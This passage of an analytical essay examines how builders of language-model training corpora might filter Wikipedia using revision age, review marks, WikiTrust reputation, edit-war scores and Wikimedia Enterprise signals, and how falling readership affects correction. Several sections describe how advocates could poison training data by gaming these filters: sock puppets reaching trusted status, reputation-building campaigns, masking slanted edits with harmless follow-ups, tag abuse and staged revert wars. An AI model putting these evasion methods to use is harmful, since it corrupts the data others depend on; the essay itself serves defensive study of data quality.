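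English Wikipedia, which matters most for training, uses a similar system on only a small number of pages. Wikimedia stopped accepting requests from other editions in April 2017, citing technical problems and the staff time needed. Only 24 editions had adopted the system by then, so a builder can't use this rule for most languages.

#### What a review mark means

The system automatically approves edits by trusted users. On German Wikipedia, an account becomes trusted after 300 edits, at least 30 of them with a comment. Someone using spelling-correction software to build up sock puppet accounts could easily reach that threshold, and their later edits would be marked "reviewed" even if nobody else had read them. The review data that Tran and colleagues used distinguishes manual from automatic approvals, so a dataset builder could copy only manually approved revisions. But experienced editors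 write most of the text, so for many articles this would mean copying a much older revision.

A manual review can be shallow too, and a bot may approve some edits. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, the backlog of unreviewed edits is "huge", and a bot handles it on Finnish Wikipedia.

Reviewers are also not asked to decide whether an article is true or balanced. *How bad (or good) is Wikipedia?* (Smallbones and Kolbe, 2025) reports that the Sunday edition of the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* checked more than 1,000 random German Wikipedia articles and found problems in over a third. Since nearly every German article has a reviewed revision, most of the articles with problems must have passed a review at some point.

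### Text that survives other people's edits

Rejecting a whole revision because of one bad sentence can also discard every other recent improvement. The builder can instead date each word or sentence separately. *TokTrack* (2017) did this for the words in English Wikipedia. Its data can be used to find the revision in which each word first appeared and how long the word survived, measured in time or in later revisions.

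Joubert's dataset does the same for sentences in French. Each sentence keeps the same identifier across revisions, so moving it to another section or changing a word doesn't make it look new. With a cruder comparison, a builder might discard a ten-year-old paragraph because someone tidied the article yesterday.

With data like this, the builder could take the latest revision of the supermarket article and drop every sentence less than 24 hours old. This would remove the bankruptcy claim but keep the corrected number of stores, which had been up for 28 hours by noon on 1 June. Because the vandal overwrote the opening sentence, the builder would also have to restore the last version of it that had survived long enough. Dropping single words would be even riskier, because if an editor had just added a missing "not", removing it would reverse the meaning of the sentence.

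Measuring how long text has survived in revisions instead of hours helps with pages that are rarely edited. If a paragraph has stood for a year on a page nobody edited, that doesn't show that anyone has checked it. If 40 later edits left it unchanged, somebody has probably read it. This isn't certain, because bots make many edits, and a person who corrects a date in one section may never look at the next.

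#### WikiTrust

WikiTrust, a system developed partly at the University of California, Santa Cruz, also takes account of who made the later edits. In *Detecting Wikipedia vandalism using WikiTrust*, de Alfaro, Pye and Adler say that authors gain reputation when other people preserve their contributions, and that text gains reputation when several authors with high reputations revise it.

To judge an edit, the system compares three revisions: the one before the edit (i), the one it produced (j) and a later one (k). If d is the amount of difference between two revisions, the edit is good when:

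**d(i, k) > d(j, k)**

An edit counts as good if it moved the article closer to its later text. Suppose the vandal who added the insult in revision 4 changed 15 words. Revision 3 is identical to revision 5, while revision 4 differs from revision 5 by 15 words. The vandal's edit moved the article away from its later text, so it counts as bad.

The system could also help a builder choose a revision. CITRIS's *Author Reputation and Text Trust in Wikipedia* describes how it could produce trustworthy copies of Wikipedia by taking a recent version of each page that has no text flagged as low-trust. This should work well against vandalism, and it is harder to cheat than a waiting period because an attacker needs other people with good reputations to leave the text in place.

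The same formula gives the advocate a good score for the paragraph about eggs. If the paragraph has 80 words, revision 1 differs from revision 5 by 81 words, which are the paragraph and the corrected number of stores. Revision 2 differs only by the corrected number. The advocate's reputation rises, and other text the advocate edits then looks more trustworthy. If 20 members of a campaign each built up a record like this, they could lightly edit one another's articles and supply the "several different authors" that the system checks for.

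### The same article under each rule

The table shows the result of applying each rule to the supermarket article, assuming that a trusted editor reverted revision 6 at 12:10, just after the builder copied the page, and that the person who restored the text in revision 5 was also trusted.

| Rule | Text copied | Vandalism | Number of stores | One-sided paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest revision | Revision 6 | Yes | 35 | Yes |
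| Stood for 24 hours | Revision 2 | No | 40 (wrong) | Yes |
| Same text live for 24 hours in total | Revision 5 | No | 35 | Yes |
| Stood for 14 days | Revision 1 | No | 40 (wrong) | No |
| One-day holding period | Revision 6 with the revert applied, which matches revision 5 | No | 35 | Yes |
| Latest reviewed revision | Revision 5 | No | 35 | Yes |
| Sentences at least 24 hours old | Revision 6 without its opening sentence | No | 35 | Yes |

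The holding period and the reviewed revision work best here. Both depend on someone spotting the vandalism, which is likely on a watched page. Choosing the text that was live for the longest total time works just as well and needs no list of trusted editors, so it would be a sensible default for English Wikipedia.

#### Stale facts and lost corrections

A one-day wait does little harm on most pages, since it can only lose changes from the last day, but those changes can include important corrections. If an editor had removed the Alan MacMasters hoax from the toaster article on the morning of a dump, a 24-hour rule would have copied the earlier revision with the hoax still in it. It would also keep a false accusation against a living person that had just been removed. Waiting treats additions and removals alike, although an unreviewed removal of a false claim does less harm than an unreviewed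 accusation.

A longer wait leaves out more useful edits. In the example, only the 14-day rule keeps out the one-sided paragraph, and it does so by going back to the 1 May revision. Across a whole encyclopedia, the same rule would miss recent deaths, election results and many ordinary corrections.

#### Pages that nobody reads

If an article gets four edits a year, each revision stays up for about three months. A hoax in that article would pass a rule that revisions must stay up for 24 hours before being copied, and most likely a one-month rule too, without anyone having looked at it.

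A builder could accept a revision only after a certain number of people have viewed the page, rather than after a certain number of hours. That would at least prevent a revision from being accepted because it went unchanged for a year when nobody was reading it. But the altered account of Amish Shah's politics had thousands of views before an administrator restored the old wording. Readers may not notice that a paragraph is slanted, and most who do will never edit it.

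### Edits that no waiting period catches

A rule based on time can catch an edit only if other editors remove or change it within that time. Editors removed about 90% of the vandalism in the 2023 study within one day, so a one-day rule would have let about 10% through.

The citations of retracted papers that Shi and colleagues examined plainly needed repair, but they lasted a median of 3.68 years. If editors had repaired them at a steady rate, waiting a day before copying a revision would have excluded about one in 1,900 of them, and waiting a year would have excluded only 17%.

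For a policy-compliant edit that nobody disputes, q is zero whether the period is an hour, a month or ten years. A reviewer who checks for obvious damage would approve the edit, and WikiTrust would raise the editor's reputation.

The 14-day rule kept out the paragraph about eggs only because the paragraph was new. If nobody edited the supermarket article after the revert at 12:10 on 1 June, a builder following the rule would copy the paragraph from 15 June onwards. Setting T to two years would keep out a campaign that began last year, but it would also keep out two years of everyone else's corrections and let in a campaign that finished three years ago.

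## Using tags, protection and dispute records as training weights

A one-sided paragraph that nobody objects to will pass any waiting period. When somebody does object, the objection usually leaves a trace on Wikipedia, such as a warning at the top of the page or repeated reverts in the edit history. A corpus builder could use these traces to give disputed articles less weight in training, or could include the warning in the training text.

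Tags, protection and dispute records are useful for finding articles that a person should review. They would make poor automatic weights because most of them reflect how much attention a page gets as well as how reliable it is.

### What editors record

Maintenance tags are the most direct warnings. An editor who thinks an article is biased or badly sourced can put a notice at the top, or mark a single sentence "citation needed". Text extraction deletes these notices, so a dataset builder has to save them first. *Wiki-Reliability* (Wong, 2021) provides machine-learning datasets built from these tags, with one file of page statistics and one of text for each type of tag.

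Administrators protect pages that vandals are likely to target, for example because the subject is in the news. Volunteers grade articles, from "stub" for the shortest to "featured" for the best. Several editors review an article before it becomes featured, but most lower grades need only one volunteer, who may never update them.

Long talk pages are another sign of a dispute, at least in English. In *Dynamics of conflicts in Wikipedia*, Yasseri, Sumi and colleagues (2012) found a correlation of 0.54 between the length of an English talk page and their measure of conflict. Hungarian editors mostly fought by changing the article, with little discussion. Some highly disputed English articles, including those on Gdansk and euthanasia, had no "controversial" tag.

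### Scoring edit wars

Yasseri and colleagues measured conflict from the edit history alone, so their method works in any language. They looked for mutual reverts, where two editors have each reverted the other at least once. A single revert often just removes vandalism, while a mutual one suggests that the two editors disagree.

For each such pair, they took the number of edits that each person had made to the article and kept the smaller number. This gives little weight to fights with vandals, who rarely make many edits before an administrator blocks them. They added up these numbers, leaving out the top pair so that a feud between two people wouldn't count as a war, and multiplied the total by the number of editors involved:

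**M = E × Σ min(Nᵈ, Nʳ)**

E is the number of editors with a mutual revert, and Nᵈ and Nʳ are the edit counts of the reverted and the reverting editor. Suppose Ana has edited an article 200 times, Ben 150, Carla 90 and Dan 60. Ana has traded reverts with Ben and Carla, and Ben has also traded reverts with Dan. The smaller edit counts in these three pairs are 150, 90 and 60. Without the top pair, the sum is 90 + 60 = 150. All four editors have a mutual revert, so E is 4 and M is 4 × 150 = 600.

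Yasseri and colleagues treated articles scoring above 1,000 as controversial, after comparing scores with people's judgements. In January 2010, about 12,000 of English Wikipedia's 3.2 million articles, or roughly 0.4%, scored above 1,000. Fewer than 100 scored above a million, and their editors never reached a lasting agreement. *Modeling Social Dynamics in a Collaborative Environment* (2014) cites an independent comparison that found the measure among the most reliable at identifying very controversial articles.

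A builder would need to adjust M before using it for training, because it almost never falls. If editors settled a fierce argument in 2008, the article still has its high score today. The increase in M over the past year would be a better guide to whether the current text is in dispute.

Even the adjusted score would miss a campaign whose edits nobody reverts. If nobody has reverted the Pro-Animal Wikipedians' additions, those additions contribute nothing to M on any of the 115 pages.

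### Wikimedia's machine-readable version

Wikimedia Enterprise sells access to many of these records as "credibility signals" and gives some of them away. Its free dataset on Hugging Face, updated in May 2026, covers 10.47 million articles in English and French. Each row holds one article, with details of its latest revision and the editor who made it, and scores for revert risk, reference risk and reference need.

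The dataset leaves out several signals that a builder might want. It uses the Structured Contents format, and Wikimedia Enterprise's *Data Model and Data Dictionary* lists what that format leaves out.

| Signal | Who or what produces it | In the Structured Contents format |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance tags | Any editor | Yes |
| Revert risk, reference risk, reference need | Wikimedia's models | Yes |
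| Editor's edit count, start date and user groups | The site's records | Yes |
| Page protection | Administrators | No |
| Number of editors watching the page | The site's records | No |
| Quality grade | Volunteers | Not among the listed signals |
| Mutual reverts | Calculated from the full history | No |

The ordinary bulk files include every article's protection and watcher count, so they are a better starting point for a builder than looking up articles one at a time. A free account allows 50,000 such lookups a month, and at that rate covering the whole dataset would take more than 17 years.

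Some fields may also change. In January 2026, staff on Wikimedia Phabricator were asking whether the data described temporary accounts accurately and working to retire the "citation needed" flag.

In a help page, Wikimedia Enterprise describes these signals as information that editors themselves use, not as "filters, rankings, or value judgements". It suggests using them for "more precise training for your LLM", but leaves the builder to judge the text.

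### One edit to the Olympics article

Wikimedia Enterprise published a sample record that shows how easily a builder could misuse a score. It describes the article on the 2024 Summer Olympics just after an editor tried to simplify the "Nations" cell in the information box. The editor had made 1,632 edits since October 2022. The page had 527 watchers and no maintenance tags, and administrators had lightly protected it until 17 August 2024. The model gave the edit a revert risk of 0.72.

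The record doesn't include what happened next. The cell now reads "206 (including the AIN and EOR teams)", so editors settled on a short version, though possibly not this one.

A builder who dropped every row with a revert risk above 0.5 would lose all 214,211 characters of the article because of a score that describes only the latest edit.

On German Wikipedia, a cut-off of 0.56 flagged 17.6% of edits. If the latest edits to articles in the dataset scored similarly, the same cut-off would remove about 1.8 million articles, around 1.5 million of them because of an edit that editors accepted. The true figure may be lower, since bots made the last edit to many pages and their routine repairs probably get low scores.

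Those repairs cause the opposite problem. In another published sample, a bot that reformatted an archive link got a revert risk of 0.16. If a vandal's edit is still in the article when a bot fixes a link, the row will show the bot's name and low score. An attacker could get the same result deliberately by adding a slanted paragraph and then making a harmless correction from an established account.

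Wikimedia is more cautious with its own tools. An early Automoderator specification on Wikimedia Phabricator treated any threshold below 0.95 as 0.95, so that communities couldn't accidentally set it far too low. In 2023, staff hoped to find a single threshold for all editions, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Set the thresholds Revert Risk models to be used*. They later calculated a separate threshold for each wiki and planned to exclude wikis where the model produced too many false alarms, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Run analysis to retrieve thresholds for high impact wikis*.

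Wikimedia Enterprise's *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert* suggests waiting for the next revision when the current one has a high probability-of-revert score. A corpus builder could instead use an earlier revision. Either choice would keep the Olympics article in the corpus and lose at most a few recent changes.

### Three ways to use a warning

**Drop the text.** The builder sets a threshold t and removes any article whose warning score s reaches it. The article's weight w is then:

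**w = 0 if s ≥ t, otherwise w = 1**

Excluding articles with a cutoff score is simple and easy to document, but a tiny difference in score can decide whether a model trains on an article. A cutoff makes the most sense for warnings about the whole page, such as a tag that marks the article as a possible hoax.

**Give it less weight.** The builder trains on a doubtful article less often, or makes each pass count for less:

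**w = 1 − s**

With revert risk as the score, the Olympics article would get a weight of 0.28, and the one with the repaired archive link would get 0.84. The second would count three times as much as the first, for reasons unrelated to either article's reliability.

Reference need suits this formula better because it covers the whole page. In a chart published by Wikimedia Enterprise, the average reference need in 2020 was about 0.39 for a random set of English articles and 0.30 for a set of top articles, which would give them weights of 0.61 and 0.70. But adding a false claim with a laundered citation would slightly raise an article's weight.

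**Keep the text and show the warning.** The builder can put a short label in front of the article, such as "neutrality disputed", so that the model learns to predict:

**P(next word | warning, earlier words)**

Labeling disputed text lets the article keep its full weight and gives the model a chance to learn that this text differs from the rest. It also restores some of what a reader of the site would see. The label could be placed next to the paragraph it concerns to avoid marking a long article for one bad section.

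### Experiments with labels

No published experiment appears to have used Wikipedia's tags, protection records or credibility signals as weights or labels in pretraining. The closest evidence comes from experiments that labeled training text with its source website.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of training, but did not train the model to predict the name. They removed the names for the last 10% so that the finished model would work without them. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens did as well on average across ten tests as one trained normally on 240 billion.

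The labels also gave users some control over the trained model. When Gao and colleagues put the address of a trivia site in front of test questions, the model got 60.9% of one set of common-sense questions right, compared with 53.6% when they used the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. A developer might similarly label a prompt "no warnings" to steer a model away from what it had learned from disputed articles.

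But random codes improved the model's average score as much as real domain names did. The benefit seems to come from learning which documents belong together, and the label's wording seems to hardly matter. A model could therefore learn that articles labelled "neutrality disputed" tend to be about wars and religion without becoming less likely to repeat their claims. Gao and colleagues didn't test whether labels make a model more cautious about repeating claims, or whether the effects survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

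The final stage of training, which omits the labels, creates another difficulty. When Gao and colleagues skipped this stage, the model's average score without labels fell to 50.3, compared with 55.7 for ordinary training. But if a builder also gave Wikipedia more weight in mid-training, as Ai2 did for OLMo 2, the labels warning of disputes would disappear just as the disputed articles began to count for more. Leaving tagged articles out of the final stage would avoid this, though it would shrink the Wikipedia portion.

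Labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) tested labels on artificial languages, where the researchers knew the hidden rules behind each text. Models trained with labels were worse at inferring those rules from short prompts but as good or better with long ones. It is unclear how far this applies to ordinary language, but because people often ask chatbots short questions, a builder who tries warning labels should test the model on short questions without labels.

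A direct test would take fairly little compute. Researchers could train three small models on versions of the same corpus, one with tagged articles left as they are, one without those articles and one with the tags shown as labels. They could then ask each model about claims that editors later corrected, and see which model repeated the fewest.

### Protection marks both danger and care

Protection is mixed evidence about a page's reliability. Administrators protect pages they expect people to damage, so a builder might give those pages less weight, but protection also stops newcomers from editing, and pages important enough to need it often have many watchers. The Olympics, for example, attracted vandals to the article about them, but also hundreds of editors who could remove the vandalism.

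Giving protected pages extra weight would be no safer. Protection preserves whatever was on the page when the protection began, and on Croatian Wikipedia the administrators who could protect pages were the people distorting its coverage of history. Protection can also expire within days, so two dumps a month apart may show different protection settings for nearly identical text.

Protection could still help the builder choose a revision. If administrators protected a page on Tuesday because of vandalism, the builder has a reason to check Monday's edits.

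### Placing tags to silence an article

Adding a neutrality tag takes one edit and no new sources. If builders were known to drop tagged articles, someone who disliked an article could keep it out of training just by tagging it. If builders instead halved the weight of tagged articles, an advocate could use ten edits to halve the weight of Wikipedia's ten main articles on AI risk and AI companies. An editor who controlled a slanted article could remove its tag to keep the article at full weight.

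The paid editors who sell protection from deletion could sell protection from tags too.

Mutual reverts take more effort to fake, but a group could do it. Suppose eight accounts split into two sides of four, each makes around 20 edits to an article, and each trades reverts with all four accounts on the other side. That makes 16 pairs. Without the top pair, M is about 8 × 15 × 20, or 2,400, well past the threshold of 1,000. Other editors would notice the fight and might report it, but the score would stay high after administrators had blocked all eight accounts.

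A builder could reduce the problem by counting a tag only if it has stood for a month and other editors have supported it on the talk page. The builder could also leave out reverts by accounts that administrators later blocked as sockpuppets. Both steps require more data than the Wikimedia dataset's single row per article.

### Muting the subjects people argue about

Dropping every article with M above 1,000 would have removed only about 0.4% of English Wikipedia's articles in 2010, but the removed articles would have included some of the subjects that most need careful coverage. Religion and politics caused fights in every language that Yasseri and colleagues examined. Their examples of English edit wars include the articles on homosexuality and the Liancourt Rocks, islets that both Korea and Japan claim.

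A model trained without the Liancourt Rocks article would still learn about the islets from news sites, blogs and forums on either side of the dispute. Those pages have no neutrality rule and no editors to add warnings. Dropping the article could easily leave the model with a more one-sided account than keeping it would.

A builder who applied one rule to every language would also suppress different subjects in each. Yasseri and colleagues found that football was a major source of conflict on Spanish Wikipedia but not elsewhere. *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration* (2024), which covers about 4.7 million reverts across 13 editions, reports more controversy about sex and sexuality on Czech Wikipedia.

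Yasseri and colleagues found that arguments on talk pages were rarely settled on their merits. More often, they ended because outsiders stepped in, people got tired, or one side outnumbered the other. A page where the fighting has stopped may be neutral, or one side may have given up, and a rule that gives more weight to quiet pages would treat both cases the same.

### Editions with few warnings

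The signals are scarcest in the editions where a builder most needs them. The free dataset covers only two languages, and Wikimedia Enterprise notes that some signals are unavailable in some editions. A small edition may also have few tags because few people read its articles critically.

A formula that scores a missing warning as zero would give full weight to pages that few people have checked. Suppose an English article has a neutrality tag that halves its weight, while a translation with the same slant has no tag. The translation would get twice the weight of the original, although fewer people had checked it. The builder should record missing data as missing rather than as zero.

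Capture also makes the dispute record misleading. A mutual revert requires two people who can both edit the page. Once administrators have blocked everyone who disagrees with them, the reverts stop and M stops rising, so a captured edition can look more peaceful than a healthy one.

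## Falling readership and the supply of editors

Reverts, warning tags and review marks come mostly from volunteers who read a page and acted on it. Many people who follow Wikipedia worry that AI will leave it with fewer such volunteers, because someone who gets an answer from a chatbot or a search summary may never visit the site or start editing it. With fewer editors, bad edits would stay up longer, and dumps would copy more of them.

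There is good evidence that AI answers reduce visits to Wikipedia. The evidence that Wikipedia has lost editors because of this is much weaker, and nobody appears to have shown that corrections have slowed as a result.

### AI answers and visits

In May 2024, Google began showing all American users AI Overviews, AI-written answers above the ordinary search results. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, estimated how many visits English Wikipedia lost as a result. Because search traffic was falling in other language editions too, they matched about 500,000 English articles with the German articles on the same subjects, and did the same with French. Google didn't start showing AI Overviews by default in the European Union until early 2025, so these editions show roughly what would have happened to English Wikipedia without AI Overviews.

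The averages from the German comparison show how the estimate works.

| Monthly search visits per article | December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |

If English traffic had fallen only as fast as German traffic, the average English article would have had about 3,764 search visits a month in the later period, but the actual figure was 5.45% lower. The comparison with French gives a shortfall of 4.82%, and the average of the two equals about 100 million lost visits a month. Most of the drop in English search traffic also happened in German, so it probably had other causes, such as the time of year.

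The effect on people who actually saw the summaries was probably larger. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so if all the lost visits were American, they would be roughly 13% of American search visits. The 5.45% estimate also depends on which edition the researchers compare with English. A comparison with Japanese articles, over a shorter period, gave a fall of 16.5%, which Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan treat only as support for the direction of the effect. And if Americans took up ChatGPT faster than Germans did in 2024, part of the 5.45% fall would be due to ChatGPT.

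*What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes the use of referrals (visits that arrive through a link on another site) as the measure. Google has answered similar research in more detail, dismissing a Pew Research Center study for using a "skewed queryset", according to PPC Land's *google disputes pew study showing ai overviews reduce clicks by half*. That complaint would be hard to make about a study that counts search visits to half a million articles. Google also says that the total number of clicks to websites is steady and that their quality is rising, meaning that fewer people go straight back to the results, according to EMARKETER's *Google denies that AI Overviews harm referral traffic, but data says otherwise*. The claim about quality matters for Wikipedia because few of the lost visitors would have become editors if they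 only wanted a fact such as somebody's date of birth.

*No Cure Without Evidence?* (Radsch, 2026) describes an experiment by Agarwal and Sen that found a much larger effect on websites in general. AI Overviews cut clicks to publishers by 40% without making people any happier with their searches. Chatbots send even fewer people to other sites. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to another site, compared with 31.1% of Google queries, though reference sites got a larger share of the visits from ChatGPT than of those from Google.

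### The wider fall in readership

The Wikimedia Foundation reported that Wikipedia's total human page views were 8% lower between March and August 2025 than in the same months of 2024, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*. Americans already had AI Overviews for most of those months in 2024, so most of the drop was in addition to the loss that Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan measured in their AI Overviews study.

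The fall has since steepened. Tarkowski and Valdelli (2026), in *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop*, report that human page views were down 11.7% on average in the first five months of 2026. May's total of 12.4 billion was the lowest for any month since the current records began in 2015.

It is unclear how much of the fall in readership is due to AI. Google began summarising Wikipedia's content on its own results pages in 2012, long before chatbots. The Wikimedia Foundation blames social media as well as AI. An essay in The Signpost argues that younger people are losing interest in reading articles at all, and that AI is speeding up the decline rather than causing it. Southern (2026), in *Visits To The Top Million Websites Fell 12%, Data Shows*, describes a wider decline across the web from an earlier peak.

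### Whether fewer readers means fewer editors

English Wikipedia has had a fairly steady count of about 40,000 contributors since 2010, according to researcher and longtime Wikipedia editor Ryan McGrady's July 2026 Techdirt article, *What 20 Million Bans Reveal About The Stress On Wikipedia’s Volunteers*. If falling readership quickly reduced the number of editors, this count should have started to fall by now.

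If experienced editors stay while fewer newcomers arrive, the total number of editors will stay steady for years and then drop. The number of new editors each month would be a better early warning, but none of the studies of AI and traffic described here reports it.

The closest direct test is a 2025 study by Lyu and colleagues, which Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan summarise. After ChatGPT's release, popular, recently created articles that resembled its output lost more views than articles that didn't. The evidence that they also lost edits was weaker. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan did not themselves estimate the effect on editing, but they cite earlier research suggesting that a larger audience gives people more reason to contribute. AI answers could therefore discourage existing editors as well as reduce the supply of new ones.

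Evidence from other sites is mixed. Participation on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, fell after ChatGPT's release, but comments on Reddit rose after people were exposed to AI Overviews, which often link to it. Stack Overflow is probably a poor guide to Wikipedia, because people can ask a chatbot instead of posting a question there, but they don't usually edit an encyclopedia to get an answer. Tarkowski and Valdelli, who think AI threatens Wikipedia's future, still list reduced editing among the "more hypothetical" effects.

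About 19% of English Wikipedia's new active editors come through Wiki Education and would arrive however few people read the site. If the number of other new active editors fell by 11.7%, matching the drop in page views, Wikipedia would get about 9.5% fewer new active editors overall, by a rough calculation. The loss would be smaller if the missing visitors were mostly people looking up a single fact.

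### What 20 million blocks show about workload

The same number of contributors now looks after a much larger encyclopedia. English Wikipedia had about 80 articles per contributor in early 2010 and about 175 in May 2025, when it passed seven million articles. Some of their new work is checking machine-written text.

The number of administrators has more than halved, from almost 1,800 in 2011 to slightly over 800, and not all of those are active. Most of that period was before ChatGPT, so AI can't be the main cause. Administrators across Wikipedia's language editions perform more than a million actions a year, according to *Fueling Volunteer Growth* (Asikin-Garmager, Liou and colleagues, 2026).

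McGrady looked for signs of strain in English Wikipedia's public log of blocks, which covers two decades and about 20 million entries. The underlying study is *The block log* (2025). The article's headline calls these entries bans, but many of them are automatic blocks on proxies, services that hide a person's IP address. Bots now block proxies in advance, which explains the sharp recent rise in the total. McGrady set these aside to study the blocks on people, and found several changes:

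- Vandalism accounted for most blocks in the early years and accounts for about a quarter now. Blocks for promotional editing and sockpuppetry have risen.
- Administrators more often give a general reason such as "disruption", partly because it is on a list of ready-made reasons.
- Blocks last longer on average.
- For many years, the most active 10% of administrators made about 80% of the blocks. In 2024 their share was 37%, largely because one very active administrator's habits changed.

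McGrady interprets this as the community protecting its articles by putting less effort into winning over newcomers. Giving a vague reason for a block saves the administrator time, but it makes the blocked person more likely to leave for good or become more defiant. If that is right, the overload reduces the supply of editors regardless of what happens to readership.

The analysis is less useful for judging how fast editors correct articles. More blocks for sockpuppetry could mean more sockpuppets or better detection, and the length of a block doesn't measure how long the bad edit stayed up. But the concentration of work looks risky. If one person's change of habits explained the whole drop from 80% to 37%, that person must have been making about two thirds of all blocks, presumably with a lot of help from software.

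### Whether fewer editors means slower correction

There appears to be no published series showing how the time to revert has changed up to 2026. The two measurements described earlier, from 2021–22 and from the newcomer study, can't serve as one because they cover different kinds of edits and count reverts differently. It seems obvious that having fewer editors would slow reverts, and The Signpost (2020) assumed that "fewer editors means reduced capacity" to maintain good articles.

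Anyone could use the public edit history to measure how long reverted edits stayed up in each month since 2015. They would need to count reverts by bots separately, because ClueBot NG works just as fast with 20,000 editors as with 40,000, and its reverts could hide a slowdown among human editors.

Falling readership could also affect how well errors are corrected, even if the number of editors stays the same. Some vandals are bored readers, so fewer visits may mean less damage to repair. But readers also report errors, and an error that nobody reads will stay. A schoolboy, for example, exposed the Alan MacMasters hoax. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

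The step from slow correction to bad text in dumps is mostly arithmetic. The number of bad edits live at any moment is:

**live bad edits = bad edits per day × average days each one lasts**

Suppose people make 1,000 bad edits a day. Editors and bots remove 900 of them after an average of 15 minutes, and the other 100 last an average of ten days. A dump would then contain about nine of the first group and 1,000 of the second. If the quick reverts took twice as long, the dump would contain about nine more bad edits. If the slow ones took 10% longer, it would contain 100 more.

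The slowest corrections therefore matter most for training data, and they are mostly on pages that few people watch. Losing editors would probably do the most harm on those pages and in small language editions.

### What the proposed remedies would do

The Wikimedia Foundation has sold access to Wikipedia's content through Wikimedia Enterprise since 2021, with Google as the first customer. It now charges AI companies including Google and Meta and slows down some scrapers, according to *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026). Automated traffic is about 35% of the total but causes 65% of the most expensive load on the servers, so there is a good case for charging heavy users. The income could also replace donations from readers who no longer see the site's fundraising banners. It wouldn't pay volunteers to edit, so it could speed up the correction of bad edits only by funding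 better tools, such as Automoderator for the many editions without a bot to revert them.

Chatbots and search summaries could be required to credit Wikipedia more clearly and link to the article. Wikipedia already receives 47.9% of the citations that go to ChatGPT's ten most-cited sources, according to an analysis reported by Search Engine Journal, and AI Overviews also cite it often. Visits fell anyway, so more links would probably bring back few readers and do little to speed up corrections. A link that let people report an error in the underlying article might do more, because it would reach readers who never open Wikipedia.

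**Recruiting editors.** Wiki Education supported 6,357 new editors in autumn 2025. To replace the hypothetical 9.5% loss of new editors, it would have to grow by about half, which seems achievable with enough money. But its students join to write an article for a course, and its published results don't show how many stay to check other people's edits. A larger intake would at first give experienced editors more to review. It might help sooner to keep newcomers who already edit, for example by giving them clearer explanations when administrators block them.

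Of the proposals here, having AI companies fund moderation has the clearest effect on the speed of correction. One company, Pangram, already does so on a small scale. It gives Wiki Education free use of its detector, which now checks participants' edits almost as they make them. In the second half of 2025, the detector raised 314 alerts about live articles, and Wiki Education says its staff were able to revert all the problematic text. Previously, such text could stay on Wikipedia for up to two and a half years before staff reviewed it.

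Larger AI companies could pay for reviewers as well as software. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan suggest compensation or revenue sharing for publishers in general, and some of that money could fund reviewers. At five minutes per edit, one full-time reviewer could check about 20,000 edits a year. Checking the roughly 595,000 German edits that Wikimedia's revert-risk threshold flagged would take about 30 reviewers one year, and a large AI company could easily afford to pay them. The money would be better spent on reviewing rarely watched pages, where corrections are slowest.

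Volunteers might object, with some reason, to working alongside paid reviewers. A reviewer paid by OpenAI would have a financial conflict of interest on articles about OpenAI or its competitors. Paying reviewers through an independent fund that chose them itself would reduce this problem, and the reviewers could also avoid articles about AI companies.
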